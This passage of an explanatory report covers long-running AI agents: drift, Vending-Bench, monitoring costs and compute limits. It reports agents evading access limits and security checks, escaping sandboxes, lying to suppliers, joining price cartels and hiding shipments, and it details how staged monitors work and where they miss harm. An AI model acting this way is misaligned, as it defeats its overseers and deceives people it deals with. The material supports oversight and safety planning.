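Here $A$ is the money in stocks that fit the goal, $M$ is the money in stocks that don't, and $T$ is the total budget. An agent that corrects its portfolio can therefore return to zero. Under the original pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at zero for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. The newer models are clearly better, but the test has also become too easy. Arike and colleagues had already advised against using it to compare future models.

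When the agents had to switch goals, most of the newer models drifted only a little, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B drifted more. Some models could identify which goal applied but still failed to act on it. In the 2025 experiments, an agent's answer when asked to state its goal was a good guide to how far it had drifted, but Menon's results suggest that the answer is less reliable. A better check is to plot the share of the agent's spending or actions that serves the goal, and to list anything it should have cancelled, sold or closed.

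### Spending without progress

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could keep a simple business going. Each agent started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agent had to order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. The individual tasks were easy, but a run lasted up to 2,000 messages and used around 25 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its lowest result was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it tried to contact the FBI.

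Every model had runs that went off course, and the agents rarely recovered from the worst loops. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the moment the context filled up, so a larger memory probably wouldn't have prevented them. The usual signs were fewer tool calls and longer stretches of waiting for the next day while sales stood still. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also sent increasingly urgent messages about a problem it had misunderstood.

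The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its rules and scoring differ, so its dollar results aren't comparable with the earlier ones. But the best models now use tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in 2025 every model, on average, eventually stopped selling.

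### Persisting after a refusal or an obstacle

A model that doesn't give up easily is more useful on a long task but also has more chances to get past a restriction. OpenAI saw this in a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring.

Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction. This model often kept trying, and sometimes found a way around it. In one task, the user had told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the task's public instructions called for publishing them on an outside website. The model spent an hour getting past the limits on external access, then published the results on the website. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked its first attempt,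 it evaded the check and told the user it was doing so.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. Tests designed for shorter runs may not give a model enough time to keep looking for a way past an obstacle. Many safety controls also judge one action at a time, and each action can look acceptable even when the sequence produces a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

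- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model further, partly to remember instructions and partly to take fewer unwanted actions without permission.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no further serious attempts to bypass the safeguards.

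The replay is encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI published no counts, and because of randomness the model may not have attempted the same actions the second time. A replay of known failures is also weak evidence about new ones. Some of the low severity was luck. One action the safeguards missed was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which did nothing only because it timed out.

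The same month, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI models under test broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and hacked into services including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A persistent agent can also become dishonest. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a supplier refused to give Claude Opus 5.5 a discount. The agent then told a rival supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the rival matched them. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

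| Model | Average balance after a simulated year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against other agents |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

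An owner who looked only at the balance would see little difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a similar test, points out that it is hard to tell from final results why an agent succeeded or failed. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, so a high score didn't require dishonesty.

The instructions probably contributed, because they told each agent that only its bank balance would count. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 at one point identified that fixing prices could break US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. The suppliers and customers are simulated, and a model may treat real ones differently. But a company that gives an agent a sales target should state what the agent may not do to reach it, and compare the claims in the agent's outgoing messages with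 the records. Reviewers should check technical logs for a permissions error followed by the same action succeeding some other way.

### Meeting hostile text

An agent reads emails and web pages into the same context as its owner's instructions, and the model can't always tell which text it should obey. An outsider can exploit this by writing text that the agent takes as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. The same confusion can occur without an attacker, as when an OpenAI model followed a website's general instructions over its user's.

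Menon and colleagues tested a simple conflict of this kind. The system prompt, where a developer sets the agent's standing instructions, gave one goal, and a user message right after it gave the opposite one. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly didn't. Putting a rule first therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The test doesn't measure resistance to attack, though, because a user's message has more authority than a stranger's email.

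Hostile text can influence an agent without containing a command. Arike and colleagues found that messages appealing to the model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest worked better than blunt demands. One email argued that the fund could help pension funds by putting profits first. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would let such a message through.

Some agents trust people too much. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in one Vending-Bench 2 run, GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before agreeing on what it was buying, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also describes a real trial at the Wall Street Journal's offices, in which a Claude agent with $1,000 to run a vending kiosk bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

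The exposure formula is least reliable here, because attackers choose their targets. Someone who finds a message that fools one agent can send it to every agent that uses the same model. Two warning signs in a log are an action unrelated to the owner's request immediately after the agent has read outside text, and a payment to an account that first appeared in an incoming email.

### Errors that spread between agents

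Agents give one another summaries, files and half-finished work, which can contain mistakes that the next agent repeats. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the simulated fund for 30 rounds, during which it drifted from its goal, and then had a newer model take over for 10 more. Some models that had not drifted on their own continued in the wrong direction. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

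In the longest goal-switching test, only GPT-5.1 succeeded. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Clearer instructions made a big difference to GPT-5-mini but little to the rest. A smaller experiment in a simulated emergency room showed that the effect also varied a lot between settings.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result is a warning for products that route work between large and small models. A strong model that performs well alone may do worse when it continues from a weak model's history. The owner should test the models together, and can give the second model the original instructions and raw data instead of the first model's full history.

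An agent can pass errors to itself through its notes. Grok 4.7, for example, wrote itself a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. Such a note can outlast the context in which the agent wrote it, so the notes deserve as much attention as the log.

Results can also spread beyond the owner's control. OpenAI quickly withdrew what its model had published, but several competitors had already used it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by an agent running Claude Opus 4.7. The spread did little harm because the result was an improvement, but a confidential document could have spread in the same way. The easiest way to trace an error through a group of agents is to search all their logs for the wrong figure and find where it first appeared. A reviewer that uses the same model as the agents may make the same mistake, so it is a weak safeguard.

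### How much the failures prove

Newer models seem to cause fewer of these problems. They resist pressure that made earlier models drift, and the best keep a simulated business running for a year. Opus 5.5 rejected the price cartels that Opus 5 joined.

Anthropic's tests of how models respond when a restriction blocks them show a similar improvement. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and in most of them a model could succeed only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 and the more widely available Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model.

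These scenarios are designed to elicit misbehaviour, so the percentages are much higher than the rate per ordinary task. But if an agent met ten such situations in a month, each with an independent 3.1% risk of escape, the chance of at least one escape would be 27%. Both 5.2 models also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

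Incident reports can't establish how common failures are, because they don't include the total number of runs. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) both record the Yue case, but neither shows how many other inboxes OpenClaw sorted without trouble. Nobody writes about the many long runs that are harmless, and most failures go unreported too. Yue's case attracted attention largely because she works on AI safety, and someone else who lost 200 emails might have told nobody.

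An organisation can estimate how often its agent runs go wrong by reviewing a random sample of them, including those that seemed to go well. If it finds no serious problem in 300 runs, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar runs have one. That doesn't hold for runs that are longer or have more access than the ones it sampled.

### A checklist for a proposed run

Few owners will know their agent's error rate before they start it, but they can usually find out how much damage one mistake could do and how many chances the agent will have to make it.

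1. **Reversibility.** List everything the agent could do that nobody can undo, such as sending a message, paying, publishing, or deleting something without a backup. Remove each permission the task doesn't need and require approval for the rest. A deleted-items folder that empties after 30 days helps only if someone looks in it before then.
2. **Access.** Judge the agent by what its accounts allow, whatever the instructions say. Give it read-only access where possible, a separate account instead of your own, and a payment limit you could afford to lose.
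3. **Duration.** Multiply the expected actions per day by the number of days, and check whether the run is long enough to trigger compaction. Test it on data as large as the real data. Divide long jobs into parts with a check between them, and make sure you can stop the agent from whatever device you will have with you.
4. **Exposure to outsiders.** Find out who can put text in front of the agent and who can receive what it produces. If strangers can write to it, don't let it take irreversible actions without approval.

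The table applies the checklist to three jobs.

| Proposed run | Reversibility | Access | Duration | Outsiders | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo on travel spending | A person reads the memo before anyone uses it | Read-only, one folder | An hour | None | Run it unattended |
| Watch for a cheap flight and buy it | Many tickets are non-refundable | A payment card | Three months | Travel websites | Let it watch unattended, but require approval to buy |
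| Tidy a work inbox | Sent mail is permanent, and deleted mail may be | Full access to the account | Always on | Anyone who knows the address | Remove permission to send and delete, and let it only suggest changes |

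## Paying for supervision in computing power and human attention

Approving each of an agent's actions is the closest form of supervision, but it works only for short jobs. The agent in the earlier example performs 2,000 actions a day. If each approval takes 15 seconds, its owner spends more than eight hours a day approving actions and gains little from having an agent. The agent also has to wait whenever its owner is away. If it requests permission to open a file at 11 p.m. and the owner sees the request at 7 a.m., it waits eight hours, even though opening the file could hardly have done any harm.

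People also tend to stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, the owner will see a harmful request about every 50 days, and by then will probably be approving requests without reading them.

Even a careful owner can miss harm that no single action reveals. Saving a customer list to a folder is ordinary, and so is sharing a folder with a contractor, but doing both with the same folder gives the contractor the list. Someone who sees only the request to share the folder doesn't know what is in it, or that 300 steps earlier the owner ruled out sharing customer data. To catch this, a reviewer usually has to read the whole trajectory, as OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents does.

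### The cost of reading a whole run

An AI reviewer can read a trajectory much faster than a person, but every token it reads costs money, and it has to reread the earlier steps each time it checks. The table shows the cost of reviewing the 100-step run from the price table, which itself costs $5.07 at Claude Sonnet 4.6's prices. It assumes that the reviewer is the same model and leaves out the cost of the reviewer's output.

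| When the reviewer reads the run | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 220,000 | $0.66 | not needed |
| Every 25 steps | 580,000 | $1.74 | $0.93 |
| Every 10 steps | 1.3 million | $3.90 | $1.15 |
| After every step | 12.1 million | $36.30 | $4.39 |

A single review at the end of the run adds 13% to its cost but comes too late to prevent anything. Reviewing after every step nearly doubles the cost, even with caching. Reviewing every 10 steps adds about 23% if the reviewer's cache lasts from one review to the next.

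A smaller reviewer would use less computing power but would probably miss more cases. OpenAI found that monitors based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than monitors based on the smaller Terra and Luna models, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. This was partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol.

### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI's solution is to check everything cheaply and save the expensive reading for whatever looks suspicious. It expanded its monitoring in summer 2026, after its models broke out of a sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the system works:

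1. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes.
2. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

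Under this rule, the agent is paused when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. If both periods run to their limit, the activity continues for about an hour. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a much faster response in one real case in September, when the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

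In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol used tools. For Astra, a then-unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, the requirement covered all inference with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment with tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

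OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covered. The proportion varied substantially between training and evaluation workloads, but OpenAI gave no range. At 20%, a lab with 120 racks can run agents on 100 and needs the other 20 for monitoring.

The 20% overhead applies only to the monitored work. If monitored inference took up 40% of a lab's computing power, monitoring would add 8% to the total. OpenAI did not disclose the share it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders can't calculate how much monitoring adds to its total computing use.

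OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) divides automated detection into four layers. Classifiers run first, and then a reviewer model reads the monitored agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. An investigative agent reconstructs suspicious cases, and can read the monitored agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, a final automated check compares the transcript with network logs before the system alerts anyone.

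OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag, because it is still assessing whether the classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic go straight to the reviewer. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and at each compaction, and OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. Cost probably varies partly because the reviewer reads everything in some streams and only a small share of others.

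### Calculating the overhead of a staged monitor

In a simple two-stage monitor, the overhead depends on three numbers. If the first stage costs a share $a$ of the activity's computing power and sends a share $f$ to a review that costs $r$ times as much as the activity it examines, then

$$\text{overhead} = a + f\,r$$

As an illustration, suppose the first stage costs 2% and flags 5% of activity for a review that costs three times the activity's own computing power. The overhead is

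$$2\% + 5\% \times 3 = 17\%$$

The review can use more computing power than the original activity because the investigator may reread a long history and run code of its own. Reviewing everything this way would add 300% overhead. The first stage makes the system practical because it uses little computing power and flags only some of the activity for review. Each additional percentage point of activity flagged adds three percentage points to the overhead.

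Adding a random 5% of the unflagged activity would nearly double the number of reviews and raise the overhead to 31%. A middle stage that uses less computing power would lower it. If a reviewer uses half the computing power of the activity itself and passes a tenth of what it reads to an investigator that uses five times the activity's computing power, the overhead is about 12%, including the random sample.

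However, each stage can miss harmful activity. If the first stage flags 90% of it and the review recognises 90% of what was correctly flagged, the monitor catches 81%. Raising the threshold for flagging reduces computing power use, but the monitor then catches less, and the overhead figure alone doesn't show what threshold a lab has set.

### The people who answer the alerts

Computing power is only part of the cost, because someone has to decide what to do about the alerts. As another illustration, suppose 10,000 agents run all day and the monitor raises one false alarm per 200 agent-hours. Each agent would cause a false alarm only about once every eight days, but together they would cause

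$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 24}{200} = 1{,}200 \text{ alerts a day}$$

Reviewing these false alarms at 10 minutes each takes 200 hours. That is a day's work for 25 people on eight-hour shifts, and covering weekends as well requires a staff of 35. At $60 an hour, the reviews cost $36 a month per agent, nearly twice as much as a $20 subscription. To bring that down to $1 a month, the monitor would have to raise no more than one false alarm per agent every 300 days.

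If one action in 100,000 is harmful, as assumed earlier, these agents would take about 200 harmful actions a day. If the monitor caught 80% of them, only about one alert in eight or nine would be real. After dismissing eight false alarms, a reviewer may dismiss the real one too.

Alerts also come in bursts. Nine reviewers on duty can handle 54 alerts an hour, slightly more than the average of 50. If a popular website changes and 300 agents trigger alerts at once, the reviewers can clear only 27 in half an hour. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the other 273 agents would have to pause, most of them probably unnecessarily.

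False alarms already limit OpenAI's system. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other traffic page people during working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, where paging is off. OpenAI is building an automatic pause that takes effect if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. The pause may stop useful work overnight, but it doesn't require anyone to be awake.

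OpenAI also monitors how outside customers use tools with its models that cross its critical threshold for hacking ability, but it doesn't routinely send those cases to its own human reviewers. The system can pause the conversation, and business customers can choose to receive alerts, but in practice the customer has to provide the human review.

Human review inside the labs is limited too. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, analysed how labs supervise their own coding agents. People at Anthropic reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026). At 10 minutes each, that is five hours of reading. OpenAI had a frontier model monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. Both companies reviewed sessions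 after they ended, so a warning could arrive after a colleague had already accepted the code.

The agent's account of its work can also mislead a reviewer. Agents submit code with an explanation of what they did and why, and people tend to accept the stated intent. Reading the record of actions before the explanation would take little extra time and make the review more independent.

### How people supervise agents in practice

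The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions through Claude Code and the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products. In Claude Code, the median turn, a stretch of unsupervised work from when Claude started until it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

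Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to give Claude missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who notices that an agent is stuck may not notice that it has copied a file to the wrong place.

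The agent's questions also provided some supervision. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent detects its uncertainty, but not when it is confidently wrong. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval for an action.

Humans had some involvement in 87% of API actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may account for more of the complex tasks.

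Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not check most of the classifications by hand. The study also predates Grok Bot, Muse and Dots. Users averaged 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to later Anthropic data covering about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. Someone who uses an agent for half the working week is unlikely to read every action.

OpenAI's researchers also intervened at least once in over half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to the company's data from the first seven months of 2026. An intervention could be a hint or a change of plan, with no safety problem involved. Still, a business that plans to leave such a task alone overnight should allow for it needing help before morning.

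### The operator's choices

An operator who can't read everything has to choose where to spend limited attention. The table compares five common controls.

| Control | Human time | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Mostly at setup | Any action outside the agent's permissions | Also blocks some useful work |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Up to a minute per request | Harm that nobody can undo | The agent waits, and the operator may overlook an action that belongs on the list |
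| Checkpoints | Several minutes per check | Long stretches of work in the wrong direction | Harm between checks |
| Spending alerts | Very little | A large bill, if someone responds | The agent keeps running |
| Stop button | None until needed | Further harm once someone notices | Someone has to notice |

**Restricted access** should usually come first, because it works overnight and needs little attention after setup. It also limits the damage if every other control fails. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that potential harm rises with an agent's access and the stakes of its task. The restrictions still need occasional review. Help Net Security describes how exceptions to permissions pile up, even though each was sensible when granted. If an exception has an expiry date, nobody has to remember to remove it.

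**Approval** takes little human time if it's required only for actions that can't be undone. In Anthropic's study, about 0.8% of API actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would need 16 approvals, or 16 minutes of a person's time at one minute each. Software development accounted for nearly half of the actions in the study, and most code edits are easy to reverse. An agent that answers customers' emails would need approval far more often.

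**Checkpoints** suit damage that builds up slowly. If a check costs $c$, the agent goes off course $h$ times an hour on average, and each further hour off course costs $L$, then checking every $T$ hours costs

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{h L T}{2}$$

per hour of running. The second term has a factor of one half because an error has, on average, been running for half the interval when the check finds it. The total is lowest at

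$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{hL}}$$

Suppose a check costs $10 and the agent goes off course once every 50 hours. If each hour off course wastes $20, the best interval between checks is about seven hours. If each hour off course costs $500, because the agent is sending customers wrong prices, the best interval is about an hour and a half. The formula applies when every check finds the problem and the damage grows steadily. Payments need approval beforehand, because a payment to the wrong account does all its damage at once.

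Spending alerts can reveal an agent that is stuck in a loop. Overnight, the operator also needs a spending cap, because an alert may go unseen. But many harmful actions cost almost nothing. Deleting 200 emails, for example, takes too few tokens to set off a $50 alert.

**A stop button** should work from the operator's phone, stop subagents and scheduled jobs, and withdraw the agent's access to other accounts. The operator should test it on a harmless job before relying on it. In an organisation, someone also needs the authority to press it. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found that labs' public documents name a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but not one that can withdraw the approval.

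As with token limits, pausing an agent is often better than ending its session. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents lets the user continue a paused session if the alarm was false. The company deliberately made the first version conservative, then tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. A false alarm mainly causes delay, especially if the agent stops at midnight and nobody restarts it until morning.

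### Who pays for monitoring

According to The Next Web, OpenAI told The Register, a technology news site, that the 20% overhead reflects internal research and that the company won't pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI must still cover it with investors' money or with revenue it could have spent on something else. Customers may also be affected indirectly, because chips used to monitor research can't serve them. If a company counted a 20% overhead against users' allowances, an allowance that used to cover 100 runs would cover 83.

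Businesses that build their own agents have further costs. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Recording every model call, reasoning step and action can become impractically expensive, and the records are spread across several companies that don't share them. The paper also cites a figure that Anthropic's real-time classifiers add over 20% to inference costs. Those classifiers look for outputs that break Anthropic's policies, while OpenAI's monitoring has a different purpose, so the similar percentages don't establish a standard cost.

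The bank also needs people to answer the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen compare these workers to computer-security analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. Among security analysts, 71% report burnout.

Monitoring often protects people who have no say in how much of it is done. Suppose monitoring adds $1 to the cost of a $5 run and removes a one-in-1,000 chance of $2,000 in damage. It prevents $2 of damage on average, so it is worth the cost. But if the operator would bear only $400 of the damage and strangers would bear the rest, spending that $1 saves the operator only 40 cents on average, which is a financial reason to skip monitoring. Making the operator legally liable for all the damage would remove that reason, if the victims could trace the harm to the agent.

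When chips are scarce, labs have more incentive to monitor less. At margins like Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, a lab with customers waiting could earn several dollars for each dollar of computing power it moved from monitoring to serving them, and it could do so without announcing it. In the two-stage illustration, flagging 3% of activity instead of 5% lowers the overhead from 17% to 11%, so the same chips can run about 5% more agents.

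Evidence that labs are doing this is limited. Help Net Security reports that monitoring rules tend to get trimmed if they have never caught anything real. This may be sensible, but it could also remove rules against rare disasters, which would have caught nothing for years. According to The Next Web, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but said that whether it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

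So far, OpenAI has done the opposite, extending its monitoring between August and November while chips were scarce. It says that its safety requirements slow its releases. A serious incident can also use more resources than the monitoring that might have prevented it. OpenAI says that securing its research systems after the summer breakout came at great cost and delayed frontier research. A lab that has just had such an incident has good reason to devote resources to monitoring, but that reason may seem weaker after a few years without one.

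Effective monitoring may also come to require more computing power and human attention. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring AI systems possible are weakening. If so, a lab that holds its overhead at 20% could get less protection each year.

The overhead is therefore a poor measure of safety by itself. A lab could have a 20% overhead for a monitor that misses most problems, or a 10% overhead for a better one. To compare them, outsiders would need to know what share of activity the lab monitors, how much harmful activity the monitor catches in tests, and how quickly someone can stop an agent. Diario TI notes that OpenAI has published its coverage and some response times, but not its detection rates. The EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems. Without such figures, a regulator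 would struggle to tell whether one reviewer for several hundred agents is enough.

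## Using limits on computing power as a safety measure

Monitoring uses computing power and people's time, and it still misses some harm. A simpler approach is to give agents less computing power, because an agent that has run out of tokens can't act. An operator can limit the computing power for one run, a lab can limit it for one of its models, and a government can limit it for a country's companies.

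### What a cap on one run can prevent

A token cap, which the operator may already use to control costs, also limits how long an agent runs and how many actions it takes. If every action carries the same small risk, fewer actions mean a lower total risk. The agent in the earlier example had a 45% chance of causing harm over 60,000 actions, and a cap that stopped it after 6,000 actions would reduce that to about 6%.

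Much of this gain disappears if the work still has to be done. An owner who replaces the month-long run with ten capped runs is back to 60,000 actions and a 45% chance that something goes wrong. The cap helps only if the owner gives up some of the work, or if ten fresh starts are safer than one long run. Fresh starts may be safer because some failures become more likely as a run goes on. The OpenAI model that published results on an outside website spent an hour getting past the limits on its access, and a 30-minute cap would have stopped that attempt.

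Capping the length of a run does little to prevent a harmful act early in it. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of deleting something important in its first 50 actions, when it first works in a real inbox, and a risk of one in 100,000 per action after that. Lowering the cap from 60,000 actions to 1,000 cuts the total risk from 46% to 3%. Lowering the cap further to 100 actions only reduces the risk to 2%, and no cap above 50 actions can reduce it below that.

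A cap limits only the money an agent spends on tokens. An agent with a $5 token budget can still make a $50,000 payment if its account allows it, so the payment account needs its own limit. A cap can also cause damage by stopping an agent partway through a change, such as after it has deleted an old customer list but before it has uploaded the new one. The program enforcing the cap should let the agent finish or undo the change before stopping it.

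The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to keep an emergency shutdown for agents as well, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Its advice followed a government-backed assessment in July that found 19 cases across 10 test runs in which agents took actions that involved real people or organisations.

### OpenAI's pause in summer 2026

In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran code for its training, then restored the service with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety.

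OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on products during the pause. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while the company used smaller runs to test its safeguards and look for evidence that its models behaved as intended.

By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, meaning the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

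In the following week, the number of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) assigned to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose 17.2%, which OpenAI says made up for about 85% of the decline. A 17% rise can nearly cancel a 59% fall because the other models started with many more chips. If Astra had $A$ chips and the others had $B$, then

$$0.172\,B = 0.85 \times 0.592\,A \quad\Rightarrow\quad B \approx 2.9\,A$$

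OpenAI didn't publish the number of chips, so the table sets Astra's starting allocation at 100.

| Models | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 100 | 41 | −59.2% |
| Others | 293 | 343 | +17.2% |
| Total | 393 | 384 | −2.3% |

These figures cover one week and only the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. The starting point was also unusual because most of the computing power used for Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. The restrictions may therefore have interrupted some safety work too. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

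Whether the substitution matters depends on the purpose of the pause. If the purpose was to reduce the danger from Astra's hacking ability, the restrictions helped even though nearly all the chips stayed busy, because they were running models that OpenAI considered less dangerous. If the purpose was to slow AI progress, a 2% fall in computing power achieved very little, because researchers can test an idea on another model and apply it to Astra later. GPT-6 Astra was public and running Dots less than eight weeks after the restrictions began.

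A pause meant to slow a lab down therefore has to limit its total computing power or specify how the lab may use the chips that become free. One option is to use them to monitor other AI activity. At OpenAI's estimated overhead of 20%, the 59 units taken from Astra would have been enough to monitor about 296 units of other activity, roughly as much as all the other models were using. OpenAI says discussions about the pace of AI should cover how best to use restricted computing power.

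Substitution can also happen between companies. If one lab stops renting chips, their owner can lease them to a rival, which then moves faster. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate this kind of pacing across labs and countries.

### Ord's argument about inference

Most government policy on computing power was designed for training. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of $10^{26}$. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025, revised in October as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*), Toby Ord argued that this approach could fail if developers improved their models mainly by using more inference.

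Ord's argument depends on where the extra inference takes place. If it takes place when customers use a model, he expects several effects:

- Possession of a model's weights matters less, because a thief or a user of an open model also needs enough chips to run it well.
- The first AI systems to match human workers have less impact, because they are expensive to run and few people can afford many of them.
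- Developers need fewer huge, power-hungry data centres, because they can spread inference over many sites more easily than a training run.
- Training thresholds become a worse guide to risk, because a model below the threshold may become much more capable when it runs for longer.

The effects are harder to predict if a lab uses the extra inference during training. The lab can let a model work on problems for a long time, train a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat the process with the new model. Capabilities could then grow rapidly inside the lab, where outsiders have little chance to observe them.

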